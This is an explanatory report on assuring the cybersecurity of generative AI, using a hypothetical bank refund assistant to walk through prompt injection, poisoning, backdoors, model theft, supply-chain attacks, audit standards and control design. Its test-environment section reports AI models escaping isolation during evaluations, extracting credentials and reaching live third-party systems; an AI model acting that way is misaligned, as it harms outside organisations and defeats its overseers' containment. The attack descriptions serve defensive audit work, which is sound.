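# Assuring the cybersecurity of generative AI systems: controls, audit methods and compliance

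## Generative AI systems, the attacks on them, and what auditors do

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Most business systems built on it use a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies use these systems to answer customers, search internal documents, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks through other programs. A secure system keeps working as its owner intends, and keeps its data private, even when someone tries to make it do otherwise. Assurance is the use of evidence to establish whether a system meets a stated standard, for someone who has to rely on the answer. Accountants developed the practice for financial statements and now also apply it to other subjects, such as greenhouse gas emissions and internal control.

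### A bank's assistant, part by part

In a hypothetical example, a retail bank runs a customer-service assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their account records and writes replies. The assistant can also refund fees of up to €200 each without staff approval. The bank rents the assistant's underlying model from an outside provider and sends requests to it over the internet.

Suppose a customer emails the bank to complain that it charged her twice for a replacement card. A program written by the bank's engineers receives the email and builds a longer text around it. This text begins with the system instructions, a standing text that sets out the assistant's job, its tone and the conditions for a refund. The program then adds documents retrieved for this email, such as the customer's recent transactions and the bank's fee policy on replacement cards. It sends the whole text to the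 model, which returns a reply to the customer and possibly a request to use a tool, a connected program that acts outside the conversation. In this case, the tool moves money. The bank's program records each step in a log. The remaining part of the system is hosting. The provider's computers run the model, and the bank's own machines, or those of a cloud company, run everything else.

The assistant is vulnerable because its instructions, the policy page and the email all reach the model as one run of text. Developers train models to put the owner's instructions first, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the models will do so. Kunter Orpak, in *Generative AI and cybersecurity* (2025), a survey of the field for auditors and control specialists, also points out that generative models can produce different outputs from the same input. An email that fails to fool the assistant once may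 therefore succeed when sent again.

### Five ways to attack it

Security specialists usually sort harm by the property it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see information, integrity means that data and actions are correct and authorised, and availability means that the system works when people need it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts attacks on generative AI in nearly the same way in its taxonomy (NIST, 2025), with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. It adds a fourth category, misuse, for attackers who get around the restrictions on what a model may produce. Someone who gets the bank's assistant to draft a scam letter has misused the system even if the bank's data and service are untouched. Several techniques appear under more than one heading because attackers can use them for different purposes.

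An email-reading assistant is most directly exposed to prompt injection. The attacker sends what looks like an ordinary complaint but includes text meant for the model, worded as though the bank had already approved a refund. If the model follows that text and calls the refund tool, the bank pays out money for no valid reason, which is a breach of integrity. The €200 limit caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so a hundred successful emails could cost €20,000. The text can instead arrive in an invoice that an honest customer forwards, which NIST classes as indirect prompt injection. Injected text can also breach confidentiality by making the model disclose another customer's transactions. Orpak cites Morris II, a worm that Cohen and colleagues described in 2024. It consists of prompts that copy themselves from one AI application to the next, and it can send spam and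 extract data. An assistant that both reads and answers email would be well suited to spreading such a worm.

Poisoning corrupts the data on which a system depends. The classic form is tampering with training data, which NIST considers hard in practice because it takes some control over the training process, but there are documented cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with Twitter users. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted doctored ransomware samples to the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from data the public sent them. Two of the three were classifiers and Tay predates today's language models, so the cases are poor evidence of how often attackers poison current systems. They do indicate that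 auditors should check whether outsiders can supply training data. For example, if the bank retrains its assistant on customers' emails, its customers can influence the training.

Even if the bank never retrains the model, an attacker can still alter the documents it retrieves. Changing one line of the fee policy could lead the assistant to refund charges that customers owe. Whether the attacker poisons the model or the documents, the damage is mainly to integrity. It can also stay hidden, because some poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

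Confidential data can leak without an attacker, for instance if the bank's program fetches the records of two customers with the same name and the model quotes from the wrong one. An attacker may also get the model to repeat its system instructions or passages it memorised in training. A subtler attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can be harmful. If the bank had trained a model on letters from customers in arrears, confirming that a named person's letter was among them would disclose the debt.

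Theft of the model is also a breach of confidentiality, though the secret belongs mostly to the provider. A thief can break into the provider's servers and copy the model, or send it many queries and reconstruct it from the answers. According to research that NIST cites, the second method cannot recover an exact copy but can yield a substitute that performs about as well. Providers limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns, but determined, well-funded attackers can get past both measures. Theft also matters to the bank because it is often a step towards other attacks. An attacker with a close copy can rehearse prompt injections in private before trying them on the real assistant.

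The fifth route is through a software supplier. The bank's program relies on code that other people wrote, perhaps a library that converts attachments into plain text. An attacker who breaks into the library's maker can plant malicious code in an update, which the bank will then install of its own accord. The attacker can then read every attachment, alter the text before it reaches the model, or shut the service down, so this attack can break confidentiality, integrity and availability. The model also comes from a supplier, and NIST describes robustness against poisoned models in the supply chain as a critical open problem. There are also easier ways to attack availability, such as sending inputs designed to make a model do far more computation than a normal request needs.

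### What assurance is, and what it is not

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, in the framework reprinted in IAASB (2021), defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion about the result of measuring a subject against criteria. The conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of people other than those responsible for the subject. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "assurance", which *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements*, from the Ugandan accountancy institute ICPAU, describes as any work that gives the recipient confidence.

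Much useful security work falls outside that definition. Suppose the bank's engineers send the assistant 500 hostile emails and four of them trigger a refund. This is testing, and its result holds for those emails and that version of the assistant. It can become evidence for assurance when someone outside the team asks whether the emails resembled real attacks, whether customers are using the same version, and whether four in 500 is within a limit the bank set beforehand, and reports the answers to the board. Monitoring means watching the live system continually, for example with an alert that sounds when hourly refunds exceed the usual number. The people who run the assistant monitor it for their own purposes, and an auditor would want to know whether the alert works.

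Certification comes closer to assurance. An outside body examines an organisation or product against a published standard and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. The bank's customers can then see that the bank passed, but usually not the evidence, and the certificate may not cover the assistant. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that developers of the most advanced models obtain security certifications and outside evaluations of particular capabilities. They found little evidence of outside assurance over governance and organisational controls as a whole. A bank that rents a model may therefore receive certificates from the provider without getting this broader assurance.

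A consultant generally works only for the client's use and benefit, agrees the scope with the client, and may help to build what the report recommends. The IAASB therefore leaves consulting outside its framework. Accountants treat an audit as one kind of assurance engagement, but *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms differently. It uses "audit" for a retrospective and somewhat punitive examination of a system's outcomes, and "assurance" for work that also covers the processes behind those outcomes, runs through the system's whole life and helps its developers to improve it. Examining processes and outcomes together, as Kim and colleagues do, has considerable merit. But an assurer who works continuously with a team to reduce its risks is moving towards consulting, and may later have to judge measures that the assurer recommended.

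### The five elements of an engagement

The IAASB identifies five elements in every assurance engagement: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. The parties are the practitioner, who does the work; the responsible party, who is accountable for the subject matter; and the intended users of the report. All three can belong to one organisation. *The five elements*, a guide from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, gives the example of managers who are responsible for an operation and a board that is the user. At the bank, the head of customer service might be responsible for the assistant, internal audit might examine it, and the board might rely on the result.

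A subject matter is suitable if people can identify and evaluate it consistently and an auditor can gather evidence about it. "The assistant" is too vague, but "the controls that prevented unauthorised refunds between January and June" is workable, provided that somebody can establish which model, instructions and tools were in use during those months. In an attestation engagement, the bank's managers evaluate the controls and publish a statement, which the auditor checks, whereas in a direct engagement the auditor evaluates the controls.

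Criteria are the benchmarks, and ICAEW considers them suitable if they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A rule that the assistant must be "secure" would lead two auditors to different answers. A rule that covered only hostile text in the body of an email would be incomplete, since attachments reach the model as well. An acceptable failure rate would not be neutral if the bank's engineers chose it after seeing the test results.

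Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Even a million log entries from a test copy of the assistant would be weak evidence about the version that customers use. The last element is a written report that gives the conclusion and its basis, at one of two levels of assurance, reasonable or limited. Sometimes an auditor cannot reach the level that the engagement calls for, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough. The international standard, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants published as *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), then requires the auditor to decline to give a conclusion, or to withdraw where the law allows it. This could realistically happen with the bank's assistant because the system is so changeable.

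### Who does what inside the organisation

Large organisations commonly divide responsibility for risk into three "lines", and some regulators require it. The Central Bank of the UAE, for example, makes banks separate business management, the control functions of risk and compliance, and internal audit. The scheme spread largely because of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which replaced its position paper on the Three Lines Model with a new text in its *Statements of Position* on July 8, 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision kept the basic structure.

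At the bank, the customer-service managers and the engineers who work with them form the first line. They own the risk of wrongful refunds, and they design and operate the controls against it. Risk, compliance and security specialists form the second line. They supply expertise, set tests, monitor results and challenge the first line's decisions. Internal audit, the third line, reports to the board and gives independent assurance on the work of the other two.

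The boundary between the first two lines is unclear. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* (2026), objects that an information security department both runs controls and advises others on theirs, so it seems to sit in both lines. He also doubts that the new model changes any decision a board would make. His objection is fair as a criticism of the labels, but for assurance it matters more who is independent of management. The earlier IIA paper states that second-line work is never fully independent of management, whatever the reporting lines. If the bank's security team built the filter that screens incoming emails and then tested it by attacking it, internal audit can use the results but has to check how the team got them.

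Anyone examining a control has to establish both its design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would reduce the risk as intended if it worked as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it worked as described over the period under examination. The IIA uses the similar phrase "adequacy and effectiveness", and COSO, an American committee whose guidance on internal control many companies follow, also considers both design and operation.

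Suppose the bank requires a check that each refund matches a real charge on the customer's account. If the model performs the check after reading the attacker's email, the injected text that requested the refund may also influence the result. That control would be badly designed even if it ran every day of the year. Ordinary program code that compares the refund with the account ledger is a sounder design, because the email's wording does not affect it. But if an engineer switched that code off for nine days in March while fixing a fault, the control did not operate effectively throughout the period. An auditor needs to examine both the design documents and the logs, because the documents would not show the nine-day gap and the logs might not show the flaw in the first design.

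In general terms, Orpak advises auditors to assess whether the organisation has suitable AI governance and to bring AI risks into its risk management and audit plans. Orpak also suggests that internal and IT auditors review and validate the outputs of language models in high-risk settings. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the third line's independence, because the IIA expects internal auditors to decline to give assurance on activities for which they are, or recently were, responsible. An auditor who approved the assistant's refunds each day would become one of its controls, and someone else would have to audit that control.

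The survey draws on published literature and does not test an audit method. On existing standards, it relies on a 2024 assessment by McIntosh and colleagues, which found significant gaps in how four widely used frameworks for security and AI management address the risks of language models. Orpak therefore ends by proposing further research on how audit, risk and internal control functions can improve assurance over the cybersecurity of generative AI, and on which control frameworks, audit methods and compliance strategies would suit the technology's particular characteristics.

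## What is being audited, and who answers for each part

Suppose the bank's board asks internal audit whether the customer-service assistant is secure. Before collecting evidence, the auditors have to decide what they mean by "the assistant", because their conclusion will apply only to that subject matter. They could examine the model, the application the bank built around it, or the organisation that runs the application.

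### Where to draw the boundary

The model is the easiest part to isolate. A tester can send it hostile text, count how often it follows the instructions in that text and publish the rate. If the provider reports that its model followed injected instructions in 2% of attempts, the bank still cannot tell whether the rate in its own assistant would be higher or lower, because the provider tested without the bank's system instructions, fee policy or refund tool. The rate also does not measure the damage, which is small when the model only drafts replies for staff to check but can be greater in the bank's assistant, which can pay out money.

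The application includes everything on the path from the customer's email to the refund: the bank's program, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the filter on incoming email and the tool that moves money. Tests at this level come much closer to answering the board's question, but they apply only to the version tested. If an engineer can rewrite the instructions without anyone's approval, the results can be out of date within a day.

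Whether an engineer can do that depends on the organisation, meaning the people and procedures that approve changes, choose suppliers and respond to alerts. An audit of the organisation can find no fault with any of these and still miss an email filter that stops nothing, because the team may have approved, documented and maintained it carefully.

An assistant could pass an audit at each of the three levels and still be insecure, because many weaknesses arise from how the parts interact. The model provider may assume that its customers screen out hostile text, while the bank's engineers assume that the provider has trained the model to resist it. An auditor who examined only one party might accept its reasoning, and hostile text would still reach the refund tool. Equally, a poor result at one level does not always mean that the assistant is insecure. The bank may be able to accept a model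 that often obeys injected text if the ledger check blocks the resulting refunds.

A wide boundary is therefore more useful to the board but harder to support with evidence, since the bank's auditors cannot inspect the place where the provider trains its models. It is better to choose a boundary they can support and to write down what lies outside it. For example, the auditors could state that their report on the refund controls from January to June covers the bank's program, instructions, documents and change approvals, but not controls at the model provider or the cloud company. Without that statement, a director who reads that "refund controls were effective" would probably assume that somebody had checked how the provider protects the model.

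### Why an inventory comes first

Auditors begin with an inventory of the bank's AI systems, because nobody can draw a boundary around a system the bank does not know it has. The inventory records each system's owner, its purpose, its model and version, the data it can reach, the tools it can operate and its suppliers. The assistant's entry would show that it can move money, which is a good reason to examine it before a program that summarises minutes.

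The inventory also has to list software components and their versions. LiteLLM is a package that, according to the technology news site TechInformed, gives developers a single interface to more than 100 models. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that some users might have installed the package unknowingly, because other software, such as a framework for building AI agents, had installed it automatically. A bank whose inventory read "customer assistant, rented model" could not have used it to tell whether the bank was affected, but could have looked up the answer in a list of components and versions.

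Even a detailed inventory can miss AI tools that staff use without approval. If an employee pastes customers' complaints into a chatbot through a personal account, confidential data leaves the bank and no inventory entry records it. An auditor can't find such a tool by sampling from the inventory. The auditor therefore also has to start from records that exist independently of the inventory, such as web traffic, card payments to AI companies and lists of installed programs, and check that each tool they reveal has an entry.

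AI use on an employee's own phone may leave no trace in any of those records. Suppliers also add AI features to products that the bank approved years ago, so an inventory entry can become wrong even if the bank changes nothing. A ban on unapproved tools may make the auditors' work harder, because staff who break it have a reason to lie on questionnaires. The auditors can report where they looked and what they found, but should not claim that the inventory is complete.

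### Five roles at the bank

Once the bank knows what a system consists of, it can ask who is responsible for each part. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, addresses this in its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 control objectives. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) explains that the matrix maps controls to the parties responsible for them and offers guidance to five kinds of party. The table applies these five roles to the bank, which in this example runs its own program on a cloud company's machines.

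| Role | Who fills it | What they answer for | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The company whose machines run the bank's program | Buildings, hardware, separation of one client from another | Its own settings and logs |
| Model provider | The company that rents out the model | Training data, protection of the model, staff access to the bank's requests, changes to the model | The model's replies and whatever the provider publishes or discloses |
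| Orchestrated service provider | The bank's engineers, and the maker of any ready-made software they use to connect the parts | The passing of text between emails, documents, model and tools | Its own code and logs, but not how an outside maker builds its releases |
| Application provider | The bank's engineers | Instructions, refund tool, ledger check, logging | Everything |
| AI customer | The customer-service department | What staff use the assistant for, review of refunds, handling of complaints | Everything |

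The bank fills two of the roles alone and shares a third. If it had bought a finished assistant from a software company, it would be only the AI customer, though its own customers would still complain to it if they lost money. Most of the last column would then be limited to documents the seller chose to share.

Sharing a role is risky because each party may leave a control to the other. If the bank's engineers install an outside package to connect the assistant to the model, the package's maker answers for the safety of each release, and the engineers answer for choosing which release to install and when. An auditor would want one named owner for each control and would be especially wary if the owner were listed as "shared".

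The bank has to rely on evidence produced by others for several important controls that it cannot observe. It cannot see the provider's own suppliers, who at the provider can copy the model, how the provider checks training data for poisoning, or whether the provider's staff read customers' emails in the request logs. It also may not notice when the provider replaces the model with a newer version under the same name, which would leave the bank relying on test results for a model it no longer uses.

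### How to read a SOC 2 report

Suppliers often offer a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report as evidence, in which an independent accountant gives a conclusion on the supplier's controls. The American accountancy institute AICPA, whose rules govern these reports, lets them address five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The report results from an attestation engagement, so the accountant examines a statement by the supplier's managers.

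A reader should first identify the exact system audited, which the report's title usually names. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, obtained a report whose full title names its "Production Inspect Action Platform" and the suitability of the design of its security controls as of August 1, 2025 (METR, *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, 2025). The report covers only the design of that platform's security controls on that date, and does not establish that the controls were working then or later.

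A Type 2 report covers the operating effectiveness of controls over a period. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, quotes the adviser Jeff Brown's reminder that even a Type 2 report attests only that particular controls worked during a limited time, and was never a guarantee of security. The report's period can easily differ from the one the reader needs. If the provider's report runs from October to March and the bank's audit runs from January to June, nobody has examined the provider's controls for the second half of the audit period. Suppliers often fill such gaps with a letter from their managers, which no auditor has checked, stating that nothing important has changed.

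A supplier can ask its auditor to include its subcontractors' controls in the report or to carve them out, and a carve-out may remove much of what the customer cares about. If the model provider rents its computers from a cloud company and carves that company out, the bank also needs the cloud company's report, which may have exclusions of its own. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to check whether the report covers the services they depend on or carves them out.

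The report also lists controls that the customer must operate for the supplier's controls to achieve their purpose. The provider's auditor might assume that each customer keeps its access key secret and removes access for staff who leave. If one of the bank's engineers pastes the key into a shared document, a thief can use the bank's account even though every control at the provider worked. The bank should match each item on the list to one of its own controls and name someone responsible for it. This is tedious, and I suspect customers often skip it.

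A Type 2 report sets out the auditor's tests and any failures. Its overall conclusion can be favourable even if, say, two of 25 former employees kept their access for a month, so the customer has to judge whether such a failure matters to its own use of the service. Mondaq suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should arouse curiosity. A report with no failures may still include no test of prompt injection, because SOC 2 concerns the security of systems in general.

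### ISO certificates and STAR for AI

Customers learn less about individual controls from a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for AI. They normally receive a page or two with the organisation's name, the dates and a scope statement.

The scope statement therefore deserves the closest reading. If it covers "the development of language models at the London office", it may exclude the online service that the bank uses and the support staff in another city who can read the bank's requests. A customer can also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the organisation lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving others out. This document doesn't show how well each control works.

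The Cloud Security Alliance built STAR for AI, a scheme with a public registry, to add evidence specifically about AI security. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the scheme's tiers. At Level 1, a supplier publishes its answers to a questionnaire about the controls in the matrix. The supplier can then have a program score the answers and add a badge called Valid-AI-ted. Neither step involves an outside audit. The program can catch vague or incomplete answers but cannot detect a false answer that is clear and complete.

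Level 2 is harder to interpret because the scheme has changed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) describes the version launched in November 2025, which required a supplier to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score. An outside auditor had therefore checked how the supplier managed AI, but the supplier's answers on specific security controls could reach the registry without an auditor testing them. A supplier could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented the gaps and included a plan and a date for closing them.

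According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (March 2026), certification extends the scope of an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 management system, and auditors score how maturely the organisation manages the controls in the matrix. Suppliers can also extend a SOC 2 engagement to cover AI. Either way, someone other than the supplier now assesses the AI controls, which is a real improvement. But two suppliers at Level 2 may have very different evidence behind the label, so the bank should ask each one when and by which route it obtained the label.

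| Evidence | Who checks it | What the customer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Independent accountant, design at one date | Whether the controls ever worked |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Independent accountant, operation over a period | What happened afterwards, and what the report carves out |
| ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate | Independent certification body | Whether the scope includes the service, and how individual controls perform |
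| STAR for AI Level 1 | The supplier, with optional automated scoring | Whether the answers are true |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Depends on date and route | Which controls an outside auditor tested |

### LiteLLM and Delve

The LiteLLM compromise shows how far such evidence can be from where an attack occurs. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the package, built to collect passwords and access keys, on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) gives the same versions and date, and links the attack to a campaign that had begun five days earlier with the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner.

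The harm was out of proportion to the 40 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including Samsung's and Cisco's. The companies that own these domains had data exposed, but attackers did not necessarily go on to break into each of them.

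In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame the attack on three weaknesses in how the company built and released its software. All the build steps shared one environment, long-lived release keys were available in it, and the company had not pinned the version of the Trivy scanner it ran. The attackers compromised the scanner and obtained the keys through it. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in the main copy of LiteLLM's source, so an auditor who had limited the audit to that code would have found nothing wrong.

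At the time, the company's website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Delve, a start-up selling software that automates compliance work, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certifications. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver had already accused the start-up of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and of generating identical reports that auditors signed without proper independence. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve steered most customers to a small group of audit firms.

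Delve disputes the accusations, saying that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Delve also offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had accepted Delve, quietly dropped it, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), but this does not settle whether the allegations are true.

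An honest and competent auditor could have given LiteLLM's hosted service a favourable report if the release process was outside the scope, so the known facts do not support the conclusion that false paperwork led to the breach. The March attack affected people who installed the package from PyPI, but not users of the hosted service or the official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software. If the release process was inside the scope, the auditor should have asked about the shared environment and the long-lived keys. LiteLLM offered its reports on request to customers on its enterprise plan, so people who used only the free package could not use them to check whether the release process was in scope.

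Because of the dispute, before reading any report the bank needs to establish that the auditor exists, is licensed, is independent of the supplier and did the work. The bank can look up the licence, call the auditor, and compare the system description with the service it actually uses. A description that would fit any company is a warning sign.

After March, LiteLLM did much of what a customer might ask. It changed its release keys, separated the build steps, began signing its container images so that users could verify their origin, and brought in Google's security firm Mandiant. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would seek recertification through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find independent auditors.

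On October 21, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. This time LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published the malicious version. The signature correctly identified where the software came from, but this didn't protect users because the attackers controlled the source. The attack also put users of the official container images at risk, which the March attack had not affected.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by two members of LiteLLM's staff, traces the attack to a key that the company accidentally made public in May. Colleagues noticed the mistake and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up releases, allowing any two engineers to start and approve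 one. The attackers did so using two stolen identities. Jensen and Wang add that the attackers had gained enough authority to remove the approval rule themselves. The control was therefore weak in design as well as relaxed in operation.

An auditor who had sampled releases from the summer would presumably have found that the approval worked each time. That finding would have been correct, but it would not have helped a customer in the third week of October. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says that an independent auditor has since validated the recertification, but it gives neither a date nor the period examined. A customer has to open the report to see whether it covers October.

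### Test environments belong inside the boundary

Auditors often leave test environments out of scope because customers do not use them and nothing in them is supposed to be real. Incidents involving three AI companies in the summer of 2026 are good reasons to include them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. OpenAI found three more incidents within days and paused its testing while it improved the isolation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*.

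The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, the models extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

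All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's review. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and that the AI companies attributed this to a misconfiguration. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open.

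The bank's auditors would have had little chance of spotting this. Irregular supplies the bank's supplier, and a SOC 2 report on the provider's live service could be completely accurate without covering the test environments. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in, and it promises more rigorous assurance work on its vendors. A customer can reasonably ask a model provider whether its next report will cover test environments.

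The incidents also show why a finding about a model does not transfer to a product. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that accompany its public models because it wanted to measure what the models could do unaided. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the incidents provide little evidence of how often the public product would attack someone, but they do show how much depends on the safeguards and on isolating the test environment.

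Anthropic initially counted three incidents because its reviewers had not looked far enough to find a fourth. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the fourth, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned a much larger body of records, including training environments, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It is stronger evidence than the July review, though Anthropic was still examining itself with its own model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company plans to work with METR on an independent review.

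If every test were disconnected from the internet, testers might miss attempts by models to hack third parties. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access with cyber safeguards off, and they took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. The institute had not told them to avoid the internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes AI companies and security firms reconsidering how they test advanced models. For an auditor, an internet connection that someone chose, limited and monitored is a different finding from one that nobody knew about, even if the models behave identically.

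The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its engineers test the assistant by sending hostile emails to a copy of it, which needs a refund tool for the test to be realistic. If that tool is connected to the live ledger, a successful attack pays out real money. If the copy holds real customer records, an attack could leak them. A line in the test plan saying that the copy is isolated is the same kind of assurance that Anthropic's models received. The auditors should ask who tried to reach the live systems from the test copy, when they tried, and what happened.

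## What counts as an effective control when a model's output varies

After the bank's auditors choose which parts of the assistant to examine, they must decide which safeguards in those parts count as controls. A control is a technical or human measure meant to keep a risk within a stated limit. For the assistant, the risk might be wrongful refunds and the limit €5,000 a month. Without a limit, the auditors could not call any safeguard ineffective, because nobody would have defined how much loss is too much.

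### Controls inside and outside the model

Some controls work the same way whatever the model writes. If the assistant's account on the bank's systems cannot open payroll records, no email can make it disclose a salary. A refund cap enforced in program code rejects a request for €250 however persuasive the email. Other controls depend on the model's behaviour. An instruction to ignore commands in emails protects the bank only when the model follows it, and a filter that uses a second model to spot hostile emails works only when that model detects them.

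Microsoft (2025) similarly distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which make success less likely. It classes system instructions and its own injection filter as probabilistic and access controls as deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but says that detecting indirect prompt injection deterministically is still an open research problem. Human approval does not fit neatly into either category, because a clerk who approves refunds is not part of the model but cannot guarantee that an attack will fail.

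### Five controls at the bank

For each control, an auditor needs to know what it guarantees, how it fails, and whether its failures are independent of other controls' failures. Independence matters because controls are often stacked. If a filter and a clerk each miss one hostile email in ten for unrelated reasons, about one in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same emails, one in ten still gets through.

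An access permission guarantees that the assistant cannot reach data outside it, and it usually fails because somebody set it too wide. If the assistant's account can open every customer's record, an attacker can inject an instruction to retrieve anyone's transactions, and the permission will allow it. A tighter permission allows access only to the record of the customer who sent the email, though the bank then has to identify the sender correctly, and email addresses are easy to forge. These failures do not depend on the wording of the email, so they are independent of the model's mistakes. A permission that is wrong for one email is wrong for all of them, so an auditor can learn a good deal by reading the setting and trying one forbidden request.

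The refund cap guarantees that no single refund exceeds €200. A second cap, on each customer's monthly total, would limit repeated refunds if the code counts them correctly. For example, two simultaneous requests might both pass the check before the program records either. The code also has to identify the customer without relying on the model. If it takes the account number from the model's output, the second cap depends on the model, and an attacker may be able to spread refunds across several accounts.

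The system instruction does not guarantee protection, because it fails whenever the model gives more weight to the email than to the instruction. These failures cluster, since an attack wording that works once is likely to work again, including on other companies' assistants that use the same model. The instruction is still worth having because it takes almost no effort to add and makes successful injection less likely.

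An injection filter offers no guarantee either, and it can also block genuine complaints. If it uses the same model as the assistant, an email that works against one may well work against the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an attempt to avoid this in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One check scans incoming material for injections. A second check assesses each proposed action using only the user's requests and the agent's commands, so it never reads the web page or file that might contain the attack. The bank cannot copy this design directly, because the customer's email is both the request and the possible attack. It could give a second model only the proposed refund and the account ledger, but ordinary code already checks the refund against the ledger.

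Human approval guarantees that no refund leaves the bank until a member of staff clicks a button, but several recent experiments suggest that people often approve without thinking about the request.

### How reliably people review AI actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

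Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The counts still suggest that the testers' mistakes were related to the check's. The check missed 116 of the commands. Testers caught six of those, but would have caught about 16 if the mistakes had been unrelated. A human approver behind an automated filter may therefore add less than the two separate rates imply, presumably because some dangerous commands are hard for both to recognize.

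How often people approve unsafe requests depends heavily on what the approval screen shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 32.5% when they saw the exact action, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when they saw the same facts arranged around the action's consequence. The study was too small to establish that the consequence-based display works better than the log. Compared with the conventional prompt, the consequence-based display raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%.

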